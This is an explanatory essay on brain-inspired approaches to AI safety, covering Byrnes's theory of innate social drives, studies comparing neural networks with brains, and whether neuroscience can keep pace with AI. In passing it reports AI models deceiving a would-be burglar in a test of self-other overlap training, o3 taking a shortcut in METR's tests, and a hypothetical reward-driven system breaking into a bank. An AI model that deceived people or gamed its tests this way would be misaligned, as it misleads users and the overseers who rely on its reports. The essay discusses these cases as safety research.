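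Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict reactions such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that began as a 2024 blog post, he compares one type to the probes used in interpretability research. Both find correlations between a known signal and a large amount of unlabelled activity. Unlike the output of a researcher's probe, a Thought Assessor's output is used by the rest of the system.

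A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that this kind of learning is too indiscriminate. Someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement should become afraid of exercise bikes, which doesn't seem to happen. Byrnes replied that the bike does become weak evidence of danger, probably too weak to notice, and that later encounters with harmless bikes would erase it. Spiders on five bikes in five places would produce a noticeable fear. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test by asking people what they fear, because they wouldn't notice the weak fears.

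### From tickling to jokes

Byrnes has worked out the case of laughter in most detail. *A Theory of Laughter* starts from the view that laughter signals play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing with one another, and a play-fight can turn into a real and dangerous one. To show that an attack isn't serious, dogs bow, rats chirp at a pitch too high for people to hear, and people laugh.

He proposes a simple innate rule for producing the signal. An animal laughs, or does its species' equivalent, when the steering subsystem has some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and signs that others are present. The evidence of danger would come from the signals that normally raise the heart rate, and the evidence of safety from those that normally calm the body.

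A baby needs only the innate triggers to respond to tickling. Fingers on the neck set off a startle response, because the neck is easily injured, while a parent's familiar presence signals safety. If the tickling becomes too intense, the danger signal outweighs the safety signal, and the child pushes the hand away. On this account, we can't tickle ourselves for the same reason that our own voices don't startle us.

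As the child grows, Thought Assessors learn which situations come before these reactions, and those situations become more abstract. A face that vanishes and reappears is mildly alarming to a one-year-old. A ten-year-old may feel the same mixture when a friend teases her, because she has learned that an insult can threaten her standing and that this friend means no harm. For an adult, the sense of danger can come from a broken taboo or a moment of confusion. No innate circuit needs to represent insults or taboos, because the learned concepts trigger the old rule through the reactions they predict.

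The rule also fits some facts that a theory of jokes would not explain. The psychologist Robert Provine had assistants listen to people talking in public. The assistants judged only 10 to 20 per cent of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous. One typical remark before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!"

Evidence for the circuit itself is thinner. Marblestone writes that researchers have found such circuits in experiments with tickled rats, but Byrnes says he can't identify the neurons that carry out his rule and suspects that nobody has studied them yet. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* reports that in people, tickling and laughter activate the hypothalamus and a brainstem region called the periaqueductal grey, and concludes that we know very little about how tickling works in the brain. Activity in those regions fits the theory but doesn't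 show that any cells there weigh danger against safety. Byrnes also concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of making the theory unfalsifiable, because he can answer many counterexamples by saying that the rule is simplified.

### Another person's feelings

Compassion is harder to explain than laughter. A Thought Assessor can learn from a person's own racing heart, but people have no sensor for someone else's pain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes an explanation that depends on brief shifts of attention.

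While a woman attends to her own body, a Thought Assessor learns which of her concepts go with being in pain. When an innate detector responds to another person's face or voice, for a fraction of a second her attention shifts from her own body to that person and the Thought Assessor stops learning. If the other person looks hurt, the concept of pain becomes active, and the Thought Assessor responds weakly, as if the pain were hers. The shift of attention marks the signal as being about someone else. Because learning has stopped, her brain doesn't correct the response even though her own body is fine.

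Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It isn't inherently kind, because the innate circuit he proposes makes the pain of people we like unpleasant and the pain of people we hate enjoyable. He claims that the same circuit produces a wish to be liked or admired, which he considers central to following social norms and seeking status. The embarrassed scientist's shame is worst when she imagines her colleague's disappointment, because the innate circuit responds to that simulated disappointment. In posts from 2025, he develops these ideas under the names "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward".

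He is less confident in the more specific parts of his theory. He considers the innate detectors and the predictors that generalise from them rock-solid, feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best.

One reader doubted that the thought "she is happy" and one's own happiness have enough in common for the mechanism to work. If they did, the reader argued, people could cheat by convincing themselves that everyone around them was happy. Byrnes replied that we can't choose to believe that a sad friend is happy, because what we know limits what we can think. He declined to explain one part of his answer, saying it involved details of brain algorithms he did not want to discuss publicly. His caution is understandable given his worry about others building such a system, but readers can't check that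 part of the argument.

### Evidence for the division and for the mechanism

Marblestone reviews the evidence for Byrnes's theory and calls it "far from validated in its details", though he is sympathetic to it. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had equipped the brain with many specific training signals, and he co-authored the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues.

Some of his evidence supports the division into two subsystems. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contain many specialised innate rules, while the cortex repeats a more general design. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need many cell types whether or not the regions guide learning in the cortex.

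Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons involved in mating. These results are good evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but they don't show how a learned concept, such as a colleague's good opinion, could activate one.

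Songbirds provide the best evidence on that question. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out closer to the memorised song than expected, and less when it comes out further away. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird's brain therefore calculates a reward from something the animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Mineault and colleagues report that areas of the brain comparable to the cortex make the comparison and pass the result to the reward circuits. But the recordings do not show how the comparison circuit arose. In Byrnes's theory, something like a Thought Assessor had to form first, but other learning rules might produce the same signals.

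In the fruit fly, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. This shows that even a small brain can have many separate teaching signals, which counts against a single reward. But 20 is still far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes expects in mammals.

A computer model shows that a system can use a crude built-in signal to learn a concept that the signal doesn't contain. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave a program an innate ability to notice when one moving thing sets another in motion. Such movers are usually hands, so the program could use these events to find examples of hands. Once it could recognise hands, it could learn to detect where people are looking, on the assumption that people usually look at what their hands are doing.

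The boundary between the subsystems is also less sharp than their names suggest. Byrnes puts the hippocampus in the part that learns from scratch, yet its system of place and grid cells seems to be largely formed before an animal explores. He allows for innate wiring and innate learning rules there, so this early structure doesn't refute his view. But the more early structure there is, the less the steering subsystem is needed to explain what animals learn.

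### From brains to safer AI

The safety argument built on this theory makes four claims:

1. Advanced AI will resemble the brain in having a powerful learner and a separate source of rewards.
2. Human kindness comes partly from innate social drives.
3. Researchers can work out how those drives operate.
4. A counterpart of those drives would make an AI system care about people.

Mineault and colleagues summarise Byrnes's plan as reverse-engineering the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, editing those drives, and installing them in future AI. They do not evaluate the plan separately because it overlaps with other proposals in their roadmap.

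### Will advanced AI need built-in drives?

Many AI researchers think that language models, or systems built on them, will be enough to reach general intelligence. Such a model may store so much knowledge that it doesn't need to keep learning, and may predict well enough without a separately designed world model. If so, Marblestone concedes, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of this and researchers to turn to systems that learn continuously and plan with a world model. According to a summary of *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, his revised series of posts, he now thinks tests of "book smarts" hide large gaps in models' ability to plan and carry out long projects alone. His prediction about where progress will stall has to be checked again with each new generation of models.

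Part of the argument would still hold if he is wrong about this. Developers also train language models with rewards, so the question of what to reward arises for both kinds of system, though Thought Assessors may be relevant to only one.

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer entrepreneur, divides the brain in a similar way but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex is a model of the world and, like a map, has no goals of its own. Greed, aggression and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, so he concludes that a machine built like the neocortex would not be dangerous unless someone deliberately gave it such drives.

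Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build a cortex and stop there. An agent that gets things done needs something to make some outcomes better than others, and in a system that learns by reinforcement this is the reward function. Early in training it would probably also need a drive to explore, or it would never learn much. He sorts the possible drives into three groups:

| Drives | Examples | In people | In future AI, on Byrnes's forecast |
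|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
| The other human drives | Compassion, guilt, loyalty, hunger, fear of spiders | Yes | Only if researchers work out how they operate and developers include them |
| Drives that developers invent | Increasing a company's bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Yes, where developers find them useful |

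By default, developers would build the first and third groups and leave out compassion. A system rewarded for a growing bank balance would do useful work until it could borrow the money or break into the bank's website. Hawkins's point holds for a system that only predicts, but it offers little reassurance about systems that act, which are what companies want.

### Does kindness depend on innate drives?

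Byrnes's main evidence is that people can be intelligent without being motivated to act morally. Some people with psychopathic traits understand the world well, make elaborate plans and can explain what fairness requires, but feel little desire to be fair. He concludes that understanding ethics doesn't supply the motive to act on it. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar gap between understanding and motivation when it took its shortcut in METR's tests.

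Byrnes accepts that people learn kindness from their parents and their culture, but he thinks this learning has to rest on something the learner already finds rewarding. A child who didn't mind disapproval would have little reason to adopt her parents' rules. Psychopathy supports this only in part, because people with psychopathy may differ from others in how they learn as well as in what they find rewarding. Some of Byrnes's evidence also comes from his own acquaintances.

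Even a strong social drive has gaps. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant, one way to feel better is to stop thinking about the friend. People who work with traumatised patients sometimes burn out and leave for this reason, and Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why people don't look away more often. An AI system with only this part of human compassion might learn to avoid finding out whom it had hurt. (People also do one another deliberate harm, which is a wider objection to using them as a model.)

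### Can researchers recover the drives?

The steering subsystem is hard to study. The hypothalamus is small and lies deep in the brain, where fMRI shows little detail. Researchers can examine the circuits closely in mice, but human social instincts may differ from those of rodents. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

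Byrnes wants this work done before researchers fully understand the cortex, because he thinks social instincts are not essential for general intelligence. If he is right, understanding how these instincts work would add more to safety than to capability, which is half of what premise 5 requires. He says far more effort currently goes into studying the cortex.

Mineault and colleagues consider the broader project of inferring the brain's reward functions from data. Developers could then keep the useful rewards and discard those that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Its main weakness is that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour.

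Suppose a woman walks past a café every morning to work in a library. Perhaps the library is worth 5 to her, the café 1 and staying at home 0. Or perhaps she hates crowds, and the values are 1, −4 and 0. Both sets of rewards predict that she goes to the library. Their predictions differ only when the library is closed, when she would go to the café under the first set and stay at home under the second. A reward function that values every place equally also fits her behaviour, because no choice would then be a mistake. She may also prefer the café and go to the library out of habit, but the method of inferring rewards from behaviour usually assumes that people choose more or less rationally.

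Brain recordings could narrow the options. If dopamine neurons report the prediction error, researchers can rearrange the formula to get the reward:

*r* = δ − γ*V*(next state) + *V*(current state).

But researchers would also need to know the values. In the juice example, the error after long training is zero when the juice arrives, and it would also be zero if the juice had been worth 100 all along. So researchers would have to record while the animal is still learning, or surprise it. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine signals differ between neurons and depend on the animal's internal state.

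Another approach is to train artificial networks on different goals and see which network's activity best matches the brain's, but the best match may not be unique. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts equally well. On nine sets of visual recordings, models' scores for matching the brain have hardly improved in six years. Mineault and colleagues conclude that current tools may be unable to identify the brain's actual goals. They recommend experiments designed to distinguish between rival models, along with more research on natural decisions in which internal rewards matter.

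### Would a counterpart work in a machine?

Nobody has built a brain-like AI with human social drives, so the evidence for the fourth claim is indirect. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligent system.

A learner's concepts change, which can undermine a goal that was fixed early. Byrnes illustrates his theory with goslings, which follow the first suitable moving object they see in a short period after hatching. He suggests that a Thought Assessor learns what "mother" looks like during that period and then stops learning. A reader pointed out that if the rest of the brain keeps changing, the fixed Thought Assessor may gradually stop recognising the mother. An AI system that learned quickly could likewise lose its original concept of a person in need. Byrnes agreed that this could happen and was slightly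 sceptical that a direct remedy exists. A Thought Assessor that updated itself whenever it was confident might keep responding to the right thing, or it might drift until it responded to noise.

A concept can also fail to give a clear answer in a new case. Suppose an AI system has learned to value being helpful, and meets someone whose life is built around a false belief. Correcting the belief would be helpful in some senses and unhelpful in others. Byrnes says he has no great ideas for making a system settle such cases in a way we would endorse.

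*Self-other overlap* training is a more modest attempt to borrow from human empathy, and researchers have tried it on language models. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio described it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). Their inspiration was neuroscience research on empathy, which finds that people's brain activity is partly the same for their own experiences and for other people's. They wrote pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the difference between its activations on the two.

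In the main test, a would-be burglar trusts the model to recommend one of two rooms, and the model has a reason to send him away from the valuable object. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in Mistral 7B, from 100 to 9.3 per cent in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, and from 100 to 2.7 per cent in a model with 78 billion weights. The models lost little or no general ability.

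These effects are large, but the setting is narrow. The training prompts also concerned rooms and objects, so the models may have learned to recommend whichever room they would choose for themselves, which is the honest answer in this test. The training also weakens the distinction between self and other, which a capable model may need. An assistant can't explain a diagnosis well, for example, unless it represents what the patient doesn't yet know. More overlap between self and other also wouldn't necessarily make a model kinder. In Byrnes's theory, briefly simulating another person's feelings can lead to compassion or spite, depending on which innate circuit receives the simulation.

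According to Marblestone, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has become more optimistic about alignment because mammals have a "maternal instinct", which lets a baby strongly influence a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this "wacky-sounding" idea into a speculative research programme. Researchers would have to explain what triggers the instinct as well as how strong it is. Goslings, for example, reliably follow their mother, but if they hatch without her they will attach themselves to a boot or a cardboard box.

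## Where the analogy between brains and AI fails

Plans to give machines human social drives assume that people have traits worth copying. This is the first of the five premises, all of which face objections that don't depend on the details of any one proposal. The fifth premise, that borrowing from the brain works better than ordinary engineering and advances safety more than capability, faces several of these objections.

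### Are people safe enough to copy?

People have fought wars, committed genocide and driven other species extinct. Mineault and colleagues add that people favour their own family, political side and race, and that others can manipulate them through their mental shortcuts.

They propose copying only selected traits, such as robust perception and the ability to work out what others are thinking. They doubt that copying one admirable person would help. Even if everyone agreed on copying Gandhi, a replica with some physical details wrong, or with different experiences, might behave differently from him, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They think selected traits are easiest to copy at the upper two of Marr's levels, where an engineer can reproduce the goal or the algorithm behind one ability without copying the rest of the brain.

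Selection is much harder when simulating a whole brain. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why simulation might still be safer than other routes to general AI: we have long experience of understanding people, a simulated person would share human values, and the huge investment in scanning equipment would give the world some warning. Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each. We may not understand a simulation that thinks much faster than we do, human values include a desire for power, and crude simulations could speed up work on better ones. They still argue that a simulation only has to be safer than the other routes, which is a fair standard, but nobody can yet make that comparison.

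Some traits are also hard to select because they have both good and bad effects. Loyalty, for example, leads people to help their own side and fight the other.

Baldi and Segerie, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and a researcher at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, approach the problem from the other end. They ask how our species has survived its own intelligence, and answer that several layers of protection restrain it:

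| Layer | In people | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Innate empathy and reluctance to harm others | Architectures with a built-in moral sense, still an open problem |
| Upbringing | Parents' examples, rewards and punishments | Training on selected examples and human feedback |
| Principles | Short codes such as the Ten Commandments | A short written "constitution" |
| Law | Detailed rules for each area of life | Detailed rules that a system could look up when a question calls for them |
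| Social life | People watch one another and expect explanations | AI systems that monitor other AI systems, with people monitoring both |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Confinement, tripwires and off switches |

Only the first layer is part of the brain's innate design. A copy of an adult brain would also carry the effects of upbringing, but not the neighbours, courts and police who still restrain the adult. Our judgement that most people are fairly safe is about people who live under these restraints. Nobody knows how the same brains would behave without them, especially with far more power than any person has had.

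This objection matters more for some traits than for others. A person recognises a stop sign equally well whether or not a police officer is watching, so robust human vision can still serve as a model for AI. Human honesty and restraint are less reliable models, because it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the brain and how much from the risk of getting caught.

Baldi and Segerie conclude that developers can build outer layers for AI too, and that any safeguard societies use on people but not yet on AI is worth considering, such as rehabilitation centres. They also note that these layers together have not made people safe. One explanation they offer is that people should keep some ability to fight in case new enemies appear. If that is right, part of what makes people dangerous is useful to them but would be a hazard in a machine.

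### Similar activity, different mechanisms

Engineers can't copy a brain's solution without knowing what it is. Many researchers look for it indirectly, by finding an artificial network whose activity resembles the brain's and treating the network's design or training goal as a clue to how the brain works.

Brain-Score, an online benchmark with a public ranking, measures this resemblance. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe its usual procedure for monkey vision:

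1. Show the network the pictures that monkeys saw while researchers recorded their neurons.
2. Condense the activations of one layer into a smaller set of numbers, and fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from them.
3. Do this for every layer and keep the one that fits best.
4. Use that layer to predict responses to pictures that played no part in the fitting. The more of the neurons' variation it predicts, the higher the score.

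Other benchmarks compare similarities between pictures, as in the training methods that use representational similarity. Either kind can give a perfect score to the wrong mechanism. Suppose one system judges how animal-like an outline is, and another judges how green the background is. Each gives every picture a single number:

| Picture | Outline system | Background system |
|---|---|---|
| Robin in a meadow | 9 | 8 |
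| Cat on a lawn | 8 | 7 |
| Lorry on a motorway | 2 | 1 |
| Lorry in a meadow | 2 | 8 |

On the first three pictures, both systems place the robin and the cat 1 apart, the robin and the lorry 7 apart, and the cat and the lorry 6 apart, so their similarity tables are identical. Linear prediction is also perfect, since adding 1 to the background system's number gives the outline system's number for each one. Yet the two systems compute different things, as the fourth picture, a second lorry, shows. The outline system places it 7 away from the robin, while the background system gives it the same number as the robin.

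In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and co-authors argue that a network can predict neurons' responses well from features that people and monkeys hardly use. This can happen because shape, texture, colour and background tend to vary together in ordinary photographs. They want researchers to change one feature at a time, as experimental psychologists do, and check whether networks and people respond alike. The paper was published alongside replies from other researchers.

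Experiments from Bowers's group show that a network can score as highly similar to a brain while relying on different features of an image. In 2020 Malhotra, Evans and Bowers added a pixel to training photographs that was enough to identify the category. Networks came to rely on the pixel and did badly when it was missing or in the wrong place, whereas a person would go by the object's shape. Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues then applied the idea to similarity scores. They added small patches to photographs, placing the patches close together for categories that monkeys' neurons responded to similarly. A network that classified the photographs by their patches got a high similarity score with the neurons, although the monkeys had never seen the patches.

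*MindSet* (2024) presents a toolbox for testing neural networks with well-known psychological experiments. Linsley and colleagues describe an older test of this kind, in which Shimon Ullman and co-workers trimmed a small picture of an object a few pixels at a time. People recognised the object up to a certain point and then suddenly failed. The early networks Ullman's team tested showed no such sudden drop in recognition.

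The same problem arises outside vision. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts new choices better than older psychological models do. But Serre and Pavlick cite critics who found that Centaur sometimes predicts well even without information about the task, by using patterns in the sequence of choices. People can't make their decisions that way. Serre and Pavlick compare such models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately but wrongly explained their motion with circles upon circles.

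### Replies to Bowers

Defenders of neural networks as models of the brain have answered in several ways. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) had already suggested that if a model predicted behaviour and brain activity exhaustively, including in new instances of a task, we might accept it as an accurate model. The toy example supports this up to a point, since one well-chosen picture was enough to tell the systems apart, but someone has to think of testing a picture like the lorry in a meadow.

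Tal Golan and colleagues replied to Bowers that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, and that the failure of one network does not refute the others. This is true, but it doesn't help an engineer choose which network to copy. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) largely accepts Bowers's criticism but looks for the remedy in data and learning algorithms.

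The most useful reply for an engineer is to work out how the model computes its output. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) worry that researchers who model a brain circuit with a deep network may be replacing one system they don't understand with another. They therefore analyzed the computation in networks that predict the retina's responses. Their account, which neuroscientists can test on a real retina, is that the retina signals differences between predicted and actual input. Similarly, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. They traced its connections and found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images rather than by detecting true ones.

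In both cases the similarity score only helped the researchers decide where to look. They found evidence about the mechanism by examining the network's internal workings, and evidence about the brain has to come from experiments on brains.

### Do more capable models become more like brains?

Better AI does not always become more brain-like, so designers cannot count on gaining human strengths just by improving performance. Linsley and colleagues report that, for some years, vision networks grew more similar to neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex as they became better at recognising objects. This continued until the networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, when they predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Since then, more accurate networks have tended to predict those responses less well.

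Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared hundreds of networks from a public library with a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and 4 were more accurate. One of those 4, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

A third comparison suggests a cause. The researchers compared the parts of each picture that people clicked on in ClickMe with the parts that mattered to each network. Beyond a certain accuracy, the networks relied increasingly on things people ignore, such as watermarks and backgrounds. The network that agreed best with people had gone through adversarial training, which uses no data from brains. This suggests that resemblance to human vision may be a result of making networks robust by ordinary engineering, not the source of their robustness.

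Other large comparisons found a different trend. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Better models matched the brain more closely. The correlation between performance and similarity to the brain was 0.53 for the 594 vision models and 0.89 for the 36 language models, which read captions of the photographs. Similarity rose more slowly at higher performance but did not fall. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also finds that vision models become more like human visual cortex, and more like one another, as they perform better. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which language models' accuracy at predicting brain activity grew with the logarithm of their size.

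These results may conflict partly because the measurements differ. Linsley and colleagues used recordings from monkeys' neurons, while fMRI blurs together the activity of many neurons and may hide the details on which the best networks diverge. Differences in model size may also contribute. The language models in Shen and colleagues' study had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights, and Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity.

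Shen and colleagues also found that brain-likeness rose before performance did during training, and suggest that it may be a necessary step toward good performance. But this order doesn't establish whether one caused the other. A network might first learn general facts about pictures, which would make it resemble a brain, and only later learn to use them for the test.

Scores that compare models with brains may be too coarse to show which model is most like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain recordings from ten people who watched more than 1,000 short video clips. The top models included one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. For most brain regions, several models scored too close to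 the best one to be ranked below it. When the researchers scored the models by linear prediction, the best predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region.

Höfling and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which a network layer must match a brain region's whole profile of similarity scores across regions. Suppose one region of a person's brain scores 0.6 when compared with the same region in someone else, 0.5 with a neighbouring region and 0.2 with a distant one. A layer that scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 on those three regions matches the first score but has the wrong profile. The profiles were very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

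A high score on Brain-Score is compatible with many training goals and designs, so an engineer can't tell from the score which one to copy. Mineault and colleagues offer three explanations for the flat scores: the models are too alike, the tests separate them poorly, and small changes in the scoring can reorder the ranking.

Researchers might know which feature of the brain to copy and still be unable to build it. The brain's visual areas send signals to each other in loops, and Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that networks with such loops are hard to run at scale on today's graphics chips. They are more optimistic about changing what networks learn from, for instance by training them on the ClickMe data.

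### From a brain to a machine

A feature that protects people may offer no protection in a machine that developed differently and operates under different conditions. Seven differences between the two each undermine a particular inference from brains to AI.

Evolution shaped human traits together. Curiosity, for instance, comes with fear of heights, disgust at rotten food and a long dependence on adults. Even if curiosity is fairly safe in children, it may not be safe in an agent without these restraints. Serre and Pavlick add that brains grew more capable under evolutionary and developmental constraints, while developers improve networks by adding data, weights and computing power. A network that performs as well as a brain may therefore have reached that performance in a different way.

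People have bodies, and many of their wants end when the body has had enough. A machine whose reward system imitates ours shouldn't be expected to stop in the same way unless its designers also build in a form of satiety. Even in people, satiety is unreliable. Mineault and colleagues point out that we can't store much water but can store fat, so the reward from food never disappears completely. They cite a speculation that the brain handles money the way it handles food. A goal like making paperclips may be more like earning money than drinking water, which weakens their suggestion that homeostatic drives would stop a runaway agent.

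Learning is a third difference. Fellous and colleagues note that people learn over seconds, hours and years, whereas a language model is trained for one long period and then used with its weights fixed. A person who hurts a friend by accident may be more careful for the rest of her life, but a model with fixed weights, even one with a humanlike design, won't carry the lesson into its next conversation unless something outside the weights records it.

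Children and language models also learn from different data and training signals. An infant learns language from a modest amount of speech, together with sights, touch and other people's reactions. A language model learns from vast amounts of text, mostly by predicting the next word. If a child and a model both say that burns hurt, we can't infer that they have the same kind of knowledge or would take the same care near a stove. Baldi and Segerie estimate that raising a well-behaved adult takes about two decades, with learning and moral training combined throughout, while developers produce a leading model in about a year and do most of the alignment at the end. The success of moral training in children is therefore weak evidence that feedback late in a model's training will align it.

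Developers can also copy an AI system exactly, and its copies can share what they learn. This blocks the step from a safe individual to a safe population. A con artist who deceives one bank clerk still has to deal with the next, who may be more suspicious. If a bank used 10,000 copies of one assistant, a trick that worked on one would probably work on all of them. (Copying has an advantage for testers, who can try dangerous situations on one copy and learn about the others.)

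Speed undermines Bostrom's hope that we would understand a simulated person. One that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, so colleagues who knew its character would be dealing with someone who had years of new experience by the next day.

The last difference is that an AI far more powerful than people would have no peers among them. People cooperate partly because others of roughly equal power can refuse to deal with them, expose them or fight back, so we can't infer that the same social instincts would prevent conflict between people and such an AI. Mineault and colleagues warn that competition for the same niche often ends in conflict or in one side dominating the other. They would prefer AI to have a complementary role, which is a reason not to give it exactly the same wants as humans.

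A borrowed feature can work despite these differences. The convolutional network had no childhood, hunger or peers, but its repeated detectors still recognised objects. The differences matter most for motives and social behaviour, where engineers have to test the finished system instead of relying on the analogy. Engineers could also remove some of the differences. Fellous and colleagues favour AI systems with bodies, continual learning and perhaps a developmental phase like early childhood. But these changes would probably also make the systems more capable and independent, and the fifth premise requires a borrowed feature to add more to safety than to capability.

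### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about how people think, which helped at first, but simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power then overtook this approach. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, says that many AI researchers had accepted the lesson by about 2020, when language models based on the transformer, a design that owes little to the brain, kept improving as developers made them larger.

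If Sutton is right, a brain-inspired design that wins on a small test will probably lose to a larger ordinary model. The newest vision models gain only a little from human judgements, which would fit this pattern.

Anthony Zador has argued since 2019 that learning explains only part of what animals can do. Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution produced much of this ability, and the genome passes it on. The human genome has only about 3 billion letters, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it must contain compact rules for building useful circuits. On this view, evolution was itself a simple, general method applied on an enormous scale, and engineers who ignored its results would be wasting them. The argument shows that useful innate wiring exists, but it doesn't show that copying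 that wiring would take fewer resources than training a larger network.

Marblestone's reply is narrower. He divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and concedes that researchers have largely mastered the first two without drawing on the brain. He thinks training signals remain underexplored, and he expects neuroscience to still produce surprises there. His view fits Sutton's lesson better, because more computing power makes a system better at pursuing whatever its developers reward but doesn't settle what they should reward.

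The lesson also concerns performance, and safety properties have not always improved with performance. Mineault and colleagues note that larger models and datasets make networks more resistant to adversarial attack, but much less than one might hope. A brain-inspired method that lagged behind others in capability could still be useful for robustness, provided it worked better than the engineers' own defences.

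### Capability against safety

A brain-inspired method that works may cause a different problem by making AI more capable faster than it makes AI safe. Much of the field aims to increase capability. Fellous and colleagues recommend brain-inspired AI because it could greatly improve the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms, and Shen and colleagues hope their findings will help build more capable systems. Mineault and colleagues admit that the field has historically focused on abilities such as reasoning and acting independently.

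This worry and Sutton's lesson assume opposite things about how much neuroscience can contribute to AI. If general methods always work best, brain-inspired designs will add little to capability and do little harm. If researchers can still learn important things from the brain, publishing them could hasten the systems that safety researchers fear. So whether an advocate argues that neuroscience is powerful or that it isn't, at least part of one objection remains.

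Mineault and colleagues favour proposals that do more for safety than for capability. A method for inspecting a network adds little to its abilities directly, though developers may use what they learn to improve it. A better memory or planning system would make the network much more capable. Robust vision falls in between and is harder to judge, because a car that can't mistake a stop sign is both safer and easier to sell, and the same vision would work equally well in a weapon.

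### The pace of neuroscience

Even useful findings could arrive too late. From published recordings made since 1990, Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging methods that make active neurons light up. They compare this with estimates that the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates from data for 2010 to 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models doubles every 5.3 months.

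If these rates continued for five years, the growth would be as follows:

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | About 2 times |
| Neurons recorded at once by imaging | 1.6 years | About 9 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 64 times |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | About 1,000 times |
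| Training of leading models | 5.3 months | About 2,600 times |

The number of neurons recorded and computing power are different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far neuroscience is behind. The number of neurons is also an incomplete measure of progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) multiplies it by the recording method's time resolution, and notes that the total information also depends on the recording's length. But the slow growth in recorded neurons is a serious problem for digital twins, which need exponentially more data to improve at a steady rate.

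Mineault and colleagues think enough funding and a coordinated effort could bring the doubling time for electrode recordings down to two years, and they list projects that such an effort could tackle within seven years. Doubling every two years would mean almost sixfold growth in five years, which is still far below the figures for AI.

Another way to gain speed is to study dead tissue. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) observes that heat, light damage and scattering limit recordings in living brains, while laboratories can cut preserved tissue into pieces and image them in parallel. It proposes training a program to predict a circuit's activity from detailed images of its structure. The training would need many examples in which researchers had measured both structure and activity, and the paper acknowledges that no such dataset exists yet.

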